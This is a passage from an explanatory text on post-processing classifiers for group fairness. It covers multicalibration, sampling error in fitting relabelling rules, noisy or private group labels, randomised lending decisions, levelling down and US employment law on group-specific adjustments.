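The one-input model above shows what multicalibration adds to calibration. Its score of 0.9 for group 1 is calibrated, even within the group, because 90% of group 1 repay. But only 69% of those with feature 0 repay, compared with 97% of those with feature 1, so the score is not multicalibrated for the fair classifier that approves people with feature 1. The average error on that subset is about 0.054, and correcting it fully in both groups would produce the Bayes-optimal score.

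Accuracy falls by 30 percentage points in this failure, even though the average error α is only 0.054. The bound is consistent with this, since at that α it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. It limits the extra error to four percentage points only when α is about 0.0001, and to one point only when α is about 0.000006. The theorem thus identifies the right property, but an ordinary amount of data is too little to show that a score satisfies it closely enough.

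The theorem still requires careful training, and learning a multicalibrated score takes about as much data and computation as solving one fair-training problem directly. But the same score can then be post-processed for many criteria and tolerances without retraining or further labels. The method also stays simple when groups overlap. Ten such groups can produce 1,024 combinations of memberships, but the best thresholds depend on only ten adjustable numbers.

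Globus-Harris and colleagues tried the method on census data from Pennsylvania with overlapping groups defined by gender and race. They used ordinary gradient boosting, which does not guarantee multicalibration. With a limit of 0.01 on the gap in false positive rates, the measured gap was 0.0098 and the error rate about 0.20. But this criterion multiplies each group's gap by the share of the population that is in the group and truly negative. If that share is 1%, any gap meets the limit, so the result is weak evidence of fairness to small groups.

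### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Several newer experiments support Cruz and Hardt's findings. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) adapts a training technique to learn an offset that is added to an existing model's predictions. On three standard datasets, about income, credit and reoffending, the trade-off between fairness and accuracy was nearly identical to that of adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict the group from the first model's output.

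*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) reports a clearer advantage. Of 10,000 pairs of group thresholds tried on the scores of a logistic regression for the Adult income dataset, the best were both more accurate and more equal than models from a fair-training method by Liu and Vicente. The study chose those pairs by their results on the test data, which makes them look better than they are, but the effect should be small with 40,222 test records. Xian and Zhao also found that LinearPost did better than existing fair-training methods when the fairness requirement was strict.

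*Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares equalised odds post-processing with other fairness methods on models trained on synthetic data. The data was generated with differential privacy, which adds noise to protect the individuals in the original records. Post-processing reduced the gaps between groups more consistently than changing the data or the training, and equalised odds post-processing was stable across privacy levels. Reject option classification, which changes decisions only for people near the threshold, was the most consistent method. Calibrated equalised odds, another post-processing method, varied so much that the paper advises against using it as a default.

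Other results favour training. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, argue that post-processing often loses a lot of accuracy. Starting from the group thresholds of Zeng and colleagues for parity, they show that as the tolerance grows, accuracy recovers fastest when many people are close to the fairest classifier's thresholds. Their method trains the model's internal features to bring people closer to those thresholds, then applies group thresholds. On real datasets, it gave better trade-offs than plain post-processing and was competitive with fair training, without retraining for each tolerance.

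These gains are compatible with the theory. If the original scores had been Bayes-optimal, no change to the features could have improved on the best group thresholds. The gains therefore suggest that the scores from ordinary training were not Bayes-optimal, which is more likely with complex inputs or limited data than with the large census tables.

*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) reports a more direct success for fair training. The method repeatedly retrains a classifier, each time giving more weight to the fairness constraints it violates most, and returns a random mixture of the resulting classifiers. It outperformed six baselines across seven multi-class and three binary datasets. An earlier version was among the strongest competitors in Cruz and Hardt's study but didn't beat post-processing.

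The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Cruz and Hardt tested only two-label problems. With more labels, each score is a list of probabilities that must all be accurate, so there is more room for error. But a higher ranking for fair training is evidence against post-processing only if both methods are compared using equally good scores and the same tolerance. A study with many labels that used unprocessing would be much more informative.

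The two approaches can also be combined, as Woodworth and colleagues recommend. Zhang and colleagues tried this with equalised odds on ENEM, a dataset of Brazilian exam results, and on census income data. They trained for fairness until the gap fell below a set level, between 0.10 and 0.20, and then post-processed the model. The combination brought slight improvements in some cases but usually performed between the two methods used alone. On these datasets, at least, a developer would have done better to use only the stronger method.

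## Estimating the rule from data and testing it

So far, the counts in the running example have stood for the whole population. In practice, a deployer has only a sample, and a rule that makes the groups exactly equal in the sample will usually leave some gap in the population. The deployer therefore needs one set of records to fit the rule and another to measure the remaining gap.

### The procedure

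1. Set aside two sets of records that the base classifier did not see in training. Each record needs a true label, a predicted label and a group.
2. In the first set, count how often each combination of true label, predicted label and group occurs.
3. Solve the linear programme with these frequencies.
4. Apply the rule to the second set and compute every gap that the criterion limits, with a confidence interval for each.

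The records used to fit the rule must be new to the classifier, because classifiers do better on their own training data. In the loan experiment of Pichler and colleagues, the random forest was right about 97% of the time on its training records and 83% of the time on others. A rule fitted on the training records would therefore correct for different error rates from those the classifier has in use. Putzel and Lee avoided this problem without setting aside separate data by labelling each person using only the trees in their random forest that had not been trained on that person.

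There is no standard way to divide the records. Pichler and colleagues used 20% for training, 16% for fitting the rule and 64% for testing, while Cruz and Hardt used 60%, 20% and 20%. Cruz and Hardt computed their intervals by bootstrapping. They drew many new test sets from the test records, with replacement, computed the gap in each, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

### Sampling error in the running example

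Group B's true positive rate of 0.5 comes from 400 people, so its standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025. The rate in the population could easily be 0.46 or 0.54. The best rule under equalised odds brings group A to 0.5 and leaves group B's outputs unchanged, so any error in group B's estimate becomes a gap between the groups. The error in group A's estimate matters less, because the rule halves it (a₁ − a₀ is 0.5). Together, the two errors give the gap a standard error of 0.027, so the population gap in true positive rates could be about 0.05 in either direction even if the sample gap is zero. For false positive rates, it could be about 0.04.

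That is still far better than the original gap of 0.3. But exact equality in the sample is a poor target, because 2,000 records are too few to distinguish a gap of 0 from one of 0.03, and allowing a gap of up to 0.03 avoids 30 errors.

A deployer who has to keep the population gap below some limit needs to set a tolerance stricter than that limit in the programme. To be about 95% confident that the gap in true positive rates is at most 0.10, the deployer would set the tolerance to about 0.05, which raises the number of errors from 595 to 620.

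The test set has sampling error too. With 2,000 new people, even a rule with no gap in the population would show a gap in true positive rates of about 0.02 on average. Measuring the gap to within 0.01 would take about 54,000 people. Drawing a random final label for each test person gives the estimate a standard error of 0.034. Averaging the probabilities of a positive label instead, as Woodworth and colleagues do, reduces it to 0.027.

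### How many records it takes to detect a gap

Woodworth and colleagues analyse a simple test for equalised odds. It computes the larger of the two error-rate gaps in n records and raises an alarm if this exceeds α/2. They prove that, with probability above 1 − δ, the test passes a classifier with no gap and catches one with a gap of at least α, provided that

n > 16 ln(32/δ) / (α² · p_min).

Here p_min is the share of the population in the rarest combination of group and true label. In the running example, the rarest combination is the 400 truly positive people in group B, so p_min is 0.2. Detecting a gap of 0.1 with 95% confidence then takes about 51,700 records.

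The usual normal approximation gives about 3,700 records for classifiers near group B's operating point. The formula requires 14 times as many because it has to hold for every classifier. The proof uses general bounds on sampling error instead of the actual variance, treats every combination of group and label as if it were as rare as the rarest, and adds up the probabilities that the bound fails for each one. With 2,000 records, the formula guarantees detection only for gaps above 0.51, although the base classifier's gap of 0.3 is almost ten standard errors from zero.

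The formula is more useful for seeing how the requirement grows. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many records, and detecting the same gap takes ten times as many if the rarest combination makes up 2% of the population instead of 20%. The requirement depends on the number of people sampled from that combination, so a deployer can save effort by collecting extra records for it. The programme's loss must then use the population's frequencies, not those of the enlarged sample.

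### Fair training followed by relabelling

Sampling error is also the reason why Woodworth and colleagues recommend relabelling even after fair training. Their procedure has two steps:

1. On one half of the records, find the classifier with the fewest errors among those whose gap on these records is below a small limit.
2. On the other half, fit a relabelling rule to that classifier's outputs, again with a small tolerance.

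The first step may choose among a huge number of classifiers, and the more there are, the more likely one of them is to look fair on those records by luck. The second step chooses only four probabilities, so its result is unlikely to look fair just by luck. With high probability, the final gap is at most a constant times √(ln(1/δ) / (n · p_min)), however large the family of classifiers. Without the second step, the gap can grow with the size of the family.

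The procedure can bring the gap below α with at most a constant multiple of the records the test needs to detect a gap of α. It needs more records to be accurate as well, because the bound on extra errors depends on the family. The first step is also intractable, as described earlier, so in practice a developer has to approximate it.

### Many labels and small groups

More labels mean estimating many more frequencies from the same records. Putzel and Lee's synthetic experiments used 117 datasets of 1,000 people each, with three labels and two or three groups. The datasets differed in group sizes, how rare the labels were, and how much worse the base classifier was for minorities. Solving for each combination of four criteria and two losses on every dataset gave the 936 programmes mentioned earlier. Of the rules fitted with the plain error count, 30% never assigned at least one of the labels,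 and reweighting the loss almost eliminated this problem.

A user who looks only at accuracy would miss that the rule never assigns a certain label to anyone in a group. In the datasets with three groups, making two of the three labels rare improved the average change in accuracy by 7 percentage points, but worsened the change in the average detection rate per label by 18 points. The simplest check is to look for a column of zeros in a group's transition matrix, which means that nobody in that group can receive the corresponding label. The deployer should also report the detection rate for each label in each group, since it is zero for a label that the rule never assigns.

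Small samples cause a different failure. Putzel and Lee used five-fold cross-validation on each real dataset to fit and test rules for term-by-term equality of odds. Disparity here is the average difference between the groups' rates.

| Dataset | Records | Records per matrix entry | Accuracy before → after | Disparity before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 22,406 | 1,245 | 88% → 83% | 0.11 → 0.01 |
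| Severity of Parkinson's disease | 5,875 | 326 | 93% → 82% | 0.04 → 0.05 |
| Cannabis use | 1,885 | 105 | 74% → 61% | 0.07 → 0.16 |
| Weight category | 1,490 | 30 | 78% → 41% | 0.05 → 0.07 |

The rule gave a good result only on the largest of the four datasets. On the other three, it lowered accuracy and made the groups less equal.

Sampling error probably isn't the whole explanation, though. The rule for weight category was 73% accurate when fitted and tested on the same records. With about 1,200 records for fitting and 50 frequencies to estimate, accuracy should drop by at most about ½√(50/1,200), or 10 percentage points, on average when a rule is applied to new people from the same population. The actual drop was 32 points. Perhaps the five parts of the dataset differed systematically, as they would if someone had sorted the records and not shuffled them.

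Whatever the cause, the deployer would have noticed the problem by testing on separate records, and could then have kept the original labels. Another option is a fairness criterion with fewer equations. With two groups and five labels, parity has four equations, compared with 20 for term-by-term equality.

### Wrong group labels

Records may also put people in the wrong group, for example because a crowdworker or another classifier guessed their group. Awasthi and colleagues study equalised odds when the recorded groups contain errors but the deployer knows each person's true group when applying the rule. This could happen in hiring if an employer fits the rule on bought data and later asks applicants which group they belong to.

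They prove that the fitted rule can't increase either error-rate gap if two conditions hold:

- Among people with the same true label and true group, whether the recorded group is wrong doesn't depend on the predicted label.
- For each true label, the shares of the two groups with a wrong record add up to at most 1, and neither share is 1.

Suppose 10% of each group in the running example has the wrong group on record, independently of everything else. Each recorded group then mixes members of both groups, so the recorded groups look more alike than the actual ones. The recorded gap in true positive rates is 0.24 instead of 0.30, so the programme corrects too little. The fitted rule lowers group A's actual true positive rate to 0.55 instead of 0.50.

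The remaining gap of 0.05 is within the limit of 0.06 given by Awasthi and colleagues' theorem. Among people with the relevant true label, 8% of those recorded as members of A really belong to B, and 12% of those recorded as members of B really belong to A. The limit is the original gap multiplied by the sum of these two shares.

The rule also makes about 645 errors, compared with 670 for the rule fitted on correct records. In simulations, noise in the groups usually didn't increase the number of errors, and when it did under these conditions, the increase was tiny.

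The first condition is easier to violate. In a counterexample from the same paper, the four combinations of group and true label are equally common, and the classifier has no false positives. Its true positive rate is 0.65 in one group and 0.60 in the other. The only error in the records is that 15% of the truly positive people whom the classifier rejected in the better-served group are listed in the other group. They make up 1.3% of the population, but moving them raises the better-served group's recorded rate to 0.69 and lowers the other's to 0.57. The fitted rule therefore keeps only 83% of the better-served group's positive predictions. This lowers that group's actual true positive rate to 0.54, so the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.06 and now favours the other group.

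In an experiment on drug use, Awasthi and colleagues predicted gender from two personality scores and were wrong for 40% of people. For amphetamines, the rule fitted on the predicted gender reduced the gap among users from 0.085 to 0.076 and the gap among non-users from 0.106 to 0.065. For cannabis, the gap among non-users grew from 0.052 to 0.073. The rule fitted on true gender also increased this gap, and only about 630 people were used for fitting and as many for testing. Small samples are therefore a likely cause.

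### Private and missing group labels

Some people may be willing to reveal their group only if nobody can be sure the answer is true. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) uses randomised response, in which each person's device reports the true group with a known probability q and otherwise another group at random. The deployer sees only the reported group, both when fitting the rule and when applying it.

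Suppose q is 0.75 in the running example and the base classifier doesn't use the reported group. Of the approved repayers, 350 report group A and 250 report group B. If x and y are the true numbers in A and B, then 0.75x + 0.25y = 350 and 0.25x + 0.75y = 250, which gives x = 400 and y = 200, as in the original tables. The deployer can recover all eight counts this way without learning anyone's group for certain.

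Recovering the counts is not enough, because the rule also acts on reported groups. A quarter of group A reports B and gets B's probabilities. Mozannar and colleagues therefore write the programme in terms of the probabilities that members of each true group face on average. For a member of A with predicted label 1, this average is 0.75a₁ + 0.25b₁. The false positive rates are equal in every row of this table, so it shows only the gaps in true positive rates:

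| Rule | Gap by reported group | Gap by true group | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels unchanged | 0.15 | 0.30 | 520 |
| Treating reports as true | 0 | 0.20 | 591 |
| Corrected programme | 0.28 | 0 | 724 |

A deployer who treats the reported groups as true gets a rule that looks perfectly fair in the deployer's own data but leaves two-thirds of the original gap between the true groups. The corrected rule is fair to the true groups but looks very unfair by reported group, because the reports only partly separate the true groups and the rule must therefore treat the reported groups very differently. Equalised odds requires 670 errors when the groups are known, and privacy adds 54 more.

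It also increases the number of records needed. For two groups, let C = q/(2q − 1). The bound on the error in the estimated gap grows as C², so the number of records it requires grows as C⁴. Compared with q = 1, that is about 5 times as many records at q = 0.75 and about 900 times as many at q = 0.55.

Some people may give their true group while others give none. The deployer can then estimate the rates from those who answer, but only if answering is independent of the prediction given the variables that the criterion conditions on. For equalised odds, the chance of answering can therefore depend on both the group and the true label, while for parity it can depend only on the group. If every repayer in the running example answered but only half the defaulters did, the true and false positive rates among those who answered would be correct, but the selection rates would be 0.60 and 0.37 instead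 of 0.50 and 0.32.

Deployers can also guess people's missing groups from other features, such as surname and address. For equalised odds, even a perfectly calibrated guess from the features alone can give the wrong error rates for each group. Mozannar and colleagues show that the estimate becomes reliable with enough data if the guess also uses the true label. Each person then counts towards each group in proportion to their probability of belonging to it.

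### Groups predicted by a language model

*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* uses guesses of this kind to make classifiers from language models whose weights are secret. The deployer sees only the probabilities that the model gives to its possible answers, and doesn't know a person's group when making the decision. For a task about income and race, the procedure is:

1. Describe the person to the model and ask whether their income is above $50,000.
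2. Ask for the person's race supposing that the income is above $50,000, and again supposing that it is not.
3. Combine the answers into a probability for each pair of race and income level.
4. Correct these probabilities with a logistic regression, using records in which both are known.
5. Give the corrected probabilities to a fairness method such as LinearPost.

The experiments used five datasets and four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) and three models with public weights. The resulting classifiers had good trade-offs between accuracy and fairness with every model, and more capable models generally gave better trade-offs.

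The method's main advantage is that it needs few records. On the Adult income dataset, it reduces each person to four numbers, compared with 97 for the original table and 4,096 or more for the internal representations of the public models. With fewer than 1,000 training records, the four numbers gave the best trade-offs. With more records, their results levelled off because they had lost information that would have been useful with more data. The original table overtook them first, followed by the internal representations.

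Leaving out the questions about the group usually made the results worse. Three datasets were exceptions, and the paper gives likely explanations for two. On COMPAS, the model predicted race poorly, with a balanced accuracy of 66% when guessing would give 50%. On a dataset of short biographies, the model's occupation predictions already indicated a person's sex with a balanced accuracy of 88%, so asking about sex added little.

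Predicted groups therefore remove the need to know each new person's group, but the logistic regression and the final test still require records with true groups. A test that used predicted groups could be as misleading as the one with private reports.

### Changes in the population

A rule that passes its test can still become unfair later. How soon depends on what changes and on the criterion. Suppose the share of repayers in group B falls from 0.4 to 0.3 while the classifier's true and false positive rates in each group stay the same. The old rules then have these gaps:

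| Criterion | Gap when fitted | Gap after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 0 | 0.02 |
| Equalised odds | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy equality | 0 | 0.03 |

Equalised odds still holds when the proportion of people with each label changes, because it conditions on the true label. It fails if the classifier gets worse for one group. If group B's true positive rate fell to 0.45, the gap would be 0.05. The same can happen when a vendor replaces the model. The deployer should then run the new model on the held-out records, fit the rule again and, if there is a near tie, compare the new rule with the old one before switching.

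The deployer can easily monitor parity by counting approvals every day. Error rates are harder to monitor because outcomes may take years to arrive, and a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Randomised relabelling partly solves this problem. Under equalised odds, the rule in the running example approves 50 of group A's 500 predicted negatives at random. The share of these 50 who repay is an unbiased estimate of the share among all 500, with a standard error of about 0.06. But the rule approves no predicted negatives in group B, so the lender gets no new information about them and can't update its estimate of that group's true positive rate. To keep checking the criterion, the lender would have to approve a few of them at random, and each approval would add 0.41 expected errors.

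### Software

Three open-source Python packages cover the common cases. The equalised-odds method in AIF360 takes predicted labels for two groups and applies the kind of random relabelling rule described earlier.

Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer takes scores and can enforce statistical parity, equalised odds or equality of a single error rate, such as the true positive rate. Where one threshold per group isn't enough, it chooses at random between two thresholds.

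Cruz and Hardt wrote the third package, error-parity, because popular packages had no efficient way to equalise error rates within a tolerance. The package also takes scores as input, and it solves a linear programme to choose an operating point for each group while keeping the gaps between these points within the tolerance. A group whose point lies below its ROC curve is classified using a random mixture of thresholds.

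For accuracy equality or several labels, a general linear-programming solver is often the simplest choice. Putzel and Lee have published their code for the case with several labels.

Options and defaults change between releases, so a deployer should try the installed version on a problem with a known answer. The running example works well for this, and packages that take scores will accept the predicted labels 0 and 1 as scores. Three checks catch the most likely problems:

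- With exact equalised odds, both groups should end at (0.2, 0.5), with 670 expected errors.
- If only 100 people in each group of 1,000 are truly positive and the operating points stay the same, a package that minimises errors should reject everyone. One that returns (0.2, 0.5) is ignoring how common each label is.
- In the original example, about 50 of group A's 500 predicted negatives should become positive. If none do, the software is giving everyone the more likely label instead of drawing at random.

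## Applying the rule to people

A relabelling rule that passes its test is a table of probabilities. Applying it to individual cases requires random draws, and some people will lose a loan because of them. They may reasonably ask whether the draw was honest and whether their case should have been decided at random at all.

### Drawing a decision

For each decision, the computer looks up the probability p of a positive final label for the person's group and predicted label. It then draws a number u uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and gives the positive label if u is below p. Under the best equalised-odds rule in the running example, p is 0.6 for a member of group A with predicted label 1, so that person gets a loan if u is 0.35 but not if it is 0.72.

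With more than two labels, the computer adds the row's probabilities in a fixed order and stops at the first label that takes the total above u. If the row is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, a draw of u = 0.65 gives the second label.

When a lender draws separately for each applicant, the number of loans varies by chance. In group A, 250 of the 500 repayers get loans on average, with a standard deviation of about 10, or two percentage points of the true positive rate. A lender that decides applications in batches can reduce this variation by randomly choosing a fixed number of applicants from each predicted class, here 300 of the group's 500 predicted positives and 50 of its 500 predicted negatives. Each applicant's chance of a loan stays the same, but the standard deviation falls to about one percentage point. Under parity, choosing exactly 180 of group B's 680 predicted negatives makes the selection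 rates in the batch equal.

### Taking the most likely label

Putzel and Lee's warning against giving everyone the more likely label applies to the best rule under every criterion:

| Criterion | Label most likely to change | Chance of keeping it | Gap if everyone gets the most likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | B, predicted 0 | 0.735 | 0.18 in selection rates |
| Equal opportunity | A, predicted 1 | 0.625 | 0.30 in true positive rates |
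| Accuracy equality | A, predicted 1 | 0.60 | 0.12 in accuracy |
| Equalised odds | A, predicted 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 in true positive rates |

Under each of these rules, every label is more likely to stay than to change, so all 2,000 people get their old labels back and the old gaps return. A developer who looks only at accuracy will see this as an improvement, because under equalised odds the errors fall from 670 to 520.

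A probability of 0.6 means that 300 of 500 people should keep their label. Rounding lets all 500 keep it, and would take it from all 500 if the probability were 0.49. Rounding can therefore reverse a disparity. When a default costs 45/22 times as much as a missed repayer, many rules tie under equalised odds. One of them approves group A's predicted positives with probability 0.48 and its predicted negatives with probability 0.08. In group B, it approves predicted positives with probability 0.8 and rejects everyone else. Both groups have a true positive rate of 0.4 if the lender makes random draws with these probabilities. If the lender rounds them instead, it rejects everyone in group A and approves all 320 predicted positives in group B.

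### Repeat applications

The fairness guarantee also assumes one draw per person. Suppose rejected applicants may apply again with the same file and get a new draw each time. In group B, the equalised-odds rule involves no chance, so trying again changes nothing. In group A it helps a lot:

| Applications allowed | A: true positive rate | A: false positive rate | B: both rates |
|---|---|---|---|
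| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 and 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.50 and 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 and 0.20 |

After three tries, the original gap in true positive rates is back, and there is a new gap of 0.20 in false positive rates.

The simplest fix is to store each person's u and reuse it. This also means that an applicant whose predicted label improves from 0 to 1 can't lose a loan because of the improvement, since the lender compares the same u with 0.6 instead of 0.1. If the lender later raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.65, only people with a u between those values get a different answer.

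But someone who drew a u of 0.95 would be unlucky every time they applied. A lender can limit this by drawing a new number after a fixed period, such as a year, and by using separate numbers for separate products. Lenders also shouldn't share draws, because the same people would then be unlucky with every lender.

### Records and audits

For every decision, the lender should record the time, the group, the predicted label, the versions of the classifier and the rule, the probability p, the draw u and the final label. Without u, nobody can later tell whether an applicant was rejected by chance or by an employee who disliked them.

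A lender can also compute u instead of drawing it. A keyed hash function uses a secret key to turn an applicant's identity number, the product and the year into a number that looks random. The same inputs always give the same number, so an auditor with the key can reproduce every decision. Applicants can't predict the number without the key. The inputs should not include anything an applicant can easily change, such as the requested amount, because each change would produce a new number. If the lender deposits the key with the auditor before any applications arrive, it can't try several keys and keep the one that favours applicants it prefers.

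Besides recomputing individual decisions, an auditor can check the totals. The rule implies about 300 approvals among group A's 500 predicted positives, with a standard deviation of 11. If the log contains 340, someone has probably been overriding rejections. The auditor can also compare the files of approved and rejected people within the same row. Since the random draw doesn't depend on the file, the two sets should have similar incomes and repayment records. If the approved people are clearly richer, the independence assumption has failed, and the computed error rates no longer apply.

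### Different outcomes for similar people

Even if the random draw is honest, two people with identical files can get different outcomes. Whether that is unequal treatment depends on whether one compares their outcomes or their probabilities. Dwork and co-authors' definition of individual fairness, as Hardt and colleagues describe it, requires similar people to have similar probabilities of each outcome. Two members of group A with predicted label 1 meet this standard, since both have a 0.6 chance.

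When the classifier outputs scores, a randomised rule can fail even this standard. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) examines the rule with two thresholds per group and a fixed chance of approval between them, using the same American credit data as Hardt and colleagues. In one version, white applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 (on a rescaled range) both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the one with 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25.

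The chances also differ between groups. White applicants whose scores fall between their group's thresholds have a 50% chance, while black applicants between theirs have a 97.2% chance. No score gives a white applicant a 97.2% chance or a black applicant a 50% chance. Small and colleagues propose a criterion to rule this out, equalised individual odds, which requires any chance available at some score in one group to be available at some score in every other group. The rule for labels in the running example also violates this criterion, because members of group A have a chance of 0.6 or 0.1, while members of group B have a chance of 1 or 0.

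Their remedy replaces the flat chance with a curve. Suppose the flat rule approves people between the thresholds t₀ and t₁ with probability p. The new chance rises continuously from 0 at t₀ to 1 at t₁. In the simplest version it follows two straight lines that meet at height p, at the score

t₀ + (1 − p)(t₁ − t₀).

This meeting point keeps the curve's average height equal to p. With p = 0.5 and thresholds of 25 and 50, an applicant who scores 26 has a 4% chance and one who scores 49 has a 96% chance. Because the average is over scores rather than people, the group's error rates generally change, so the decision maker has to search again for values of t₀, t₁ and p that equalise the odds.

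On the credit data, the most accurate thresholds for each group left an equalised-odds gap of 0.28. The curves reduced it to about 0.0001 or less, as the flat rule had. On COMPAS scores, with four groups defined by race and sex, the gap fell from 0.148 to less than 0.0003. Accuracy was within 0.03 percentage points of the flat rule's in every group reported. The accuracies had to be this close because a group's accuracy depends only on its base rate and its operating point, and both rules bring the group to the same operating point.

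In both case studies, the remedy still fails equalised individual odds. The group with the lowest ROC curve keeps a single threshold, because the other groups have to come down to its level, so each of its members has a chance of either 0 or 1. At that threshold, the chance jumps from 0 to 1, the largest jump possible. By the standard of continuity, an ordinary credit cutoff therefore treats similar people more differently than a flat coin toss does, and only a rule that randomises over a range of scores can meet that standard.

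So this kind of individual fairness takes more randomness, not less. Group A's score bands in the running example show the exchange:

| Band in A | Share who repay | Chance under the flat rule | Chance under a graded rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |
| Upper | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Lower | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Bottom | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 |

Both rules put the group at (0.2, 0.5) and make 350 errors. The graded rule ranks people properly, but chance decides the outcome for 890 people, compared with 560 under the flat rule. If an ROC curve has no dents or straight stretches, then for any continuous rule, some flat rule randomises over a narrower range. The choice between them depends on whether a bad ranking matters more than the number of people whose outcomes are decided by chance.

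### Replacing the coin flip

A stored or hashed number makes a decision repeatable, but it doesn't give a rejected applicant a better reason for the decision. Two applicants with identical finances can still get different decisions because their identity numbers differ.

A deterministic rule that does better must use some fact that distinguishes the applicants. If that fact helps predict repayment, it belongs in the score, and a better score can reduce or remove the need for a lottery. In the running example, parity requires a lottery for 680 people when the lender has only labels and for 300 when it has scores. With scores, equal opportunity requires no lottery.

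Using a fact that seems unrelated to repayment is at best equivalent to a lottery, and often worse. Suppose the lender gives group A's 50 extra approvals to the first 50 predicted negatives to apply. People who apply early may be better organised. If half of them repay instead of a fifth, the group's true positive rate is 0.53 and its false positive rate is 0.17, so equalised odds no longer holds. Demographic parity would still hold, because it depends only on how many people get each label. A lender that wants a deterministic tie-break for an error-rate criterion has to test it on records, like any other rule.

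### When a lottery is fair

There is also a case for keeping the lottery when a good is scarce and several people have equal claims to it, as with places at an oversubscribed school. No fact about these people justifies choosing one over another. A lottery gives each of them an equal chance, and bribes can't influence the result.

The argument fits parity with a fixed lending budget reasonably well, because the lender has 180 further loans for group B and 680 people whom the labels don't distinguish. But it works less well for relabelling than it may seem, because those people have equal claims only when judged by their labels alone. With scores, the lender could tell someone with a 40% chance of repaying from someone with a 21% chance.

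The argument that a lottery is a fair way to ration a scarce good doesn't fit equalised odds in group A. The lender rejects 200 people there whom it was ready to approve, and it does so to match another group's error rates, not because it lacks money. A court that detained defendants at random to equalise error rates would have an even weaker defence, since it doesn't have to ration freedom.

### Levelling down

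Under equalised odds, the best rule adds 150 errors in group A and changes nothing for anyone in group B. Philosophers call this levelling down. The criticism is that it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. A member of B whom the lender wrongly rejected still has no loan, and gains nothing when more people in A are wrongly rejected too.

Hardt and colleagues reply with the incentive argument described earlier, that the decision maker now bears a loss and can reduce it by classifying better. In the running example, suppose the lender can collect data that raise group B's true positive rate from 0.5 to 0.8, with the same false positive rate. This would prevent 120 errors without a fairness constraint and 270 under equalised odds, because the lender could then also restore group A's original labels. Under equalised odds, improving the classifier for group A alone would prevent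 none. The lender therefore has more than twice as much reason to work on group B as it would without the constraint, and no reason to work on group A until the classifier works as well for group B.

The rule burdens both the lender and the applicants in group A who are rejected but would have repaid, and these applicants can't improve the model. Small and colleagues make the same observation about members of badly predicted groups, and conclude that the burden belongs with the model's owner, who can invest in better data. They are right about where the burden belongs, but the rule still puts part of it on applicants.

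The reply also depends on better predictions being available at a price the lender would pay. If a vendor controls the model, or if the useful data don't exist, the levelling down is permanent. A lender for whom defaults are costly can also comply more cheaply by rejecting everyone. I think the reply justifies equalised odds as a temporary measure with a deadline for improving the classifier, but gives little support for it as a permanent policy.

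A decision maker who wants to avoid levelling down can forbid it in the linear programme, by requiring that no group's true positive rate fall. This adds one linear inequality per group:

| Criterion | Errors using labels | Errors if no true positive rate may fall |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 594 | 594 |
| Equal opportunity | 632.5 | 688 |
| Accuracy equality | 640 | 640 |
| Equalised odds | 670 | 928 |

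Parity already satisfies the ban on levelling down. Accuracy equality satisfies it with no added loss, but does so by approving more people in group A who will default, which few would consider a success. Equal opportunity has a somewhat higher loss under the ban. With labels this weak, equalised odds becomes absurd under the ban, since both groups end up with a false positive rate of 0.68 and rejecting everyone would cause fewer errors.

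### US employment law

A relabelling rule treats groups differently at the moment of decision, which in American hiring is close to what the law expressly forbids. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has barred employers from adjusting candidates' scores on employment-related tests, using different cutoffs, or otherwise altering the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

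The section doesn't specify whether a machine-learning classifier that screens applicants is an employment-related test. If it is, every rule in the running example, including those that only add approvals, is unlawful when the groups are races or sexes. If it isn't, another provision from 1991 still generally makes an employer's practice unlawful if group membership was a motivating factor, even alongside other factors.

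Under the same statute, employers can also be liable for tests that are neutral on their face but disadvantage one of these groups, an effect called disparate impact. An employer whose practice has this effect must show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and can still lose by refusing to adopt a suitable alternative. The law may therefore give an employer a reason to close a gap while ruling out group-specific relabelling, so the employer has to change the test for everyone.

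Federal agencies have recently weakened the first half of that combination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, now prioritises claims of intentional discrimination over disparate-impact claims, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*. In June 2026 the Department of Justice issued an opinion that would presume selection procedures to be job-related. Under that presumption, the law firm Husch Blackwell reports, only a practice with no plausible connection to the job could create liability. EEO Leaders, a group of former officials, objects that the opinion contradicts Title VII and Supreme Court precedent. The wording of the statute supports the group's position, because it requires the employer to demonstrate that the practice is job-related.

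The EEOC also plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. The federal agenda projected a final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but the agency had not issued a final rule when the law firm Ogletree described the plan. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review.

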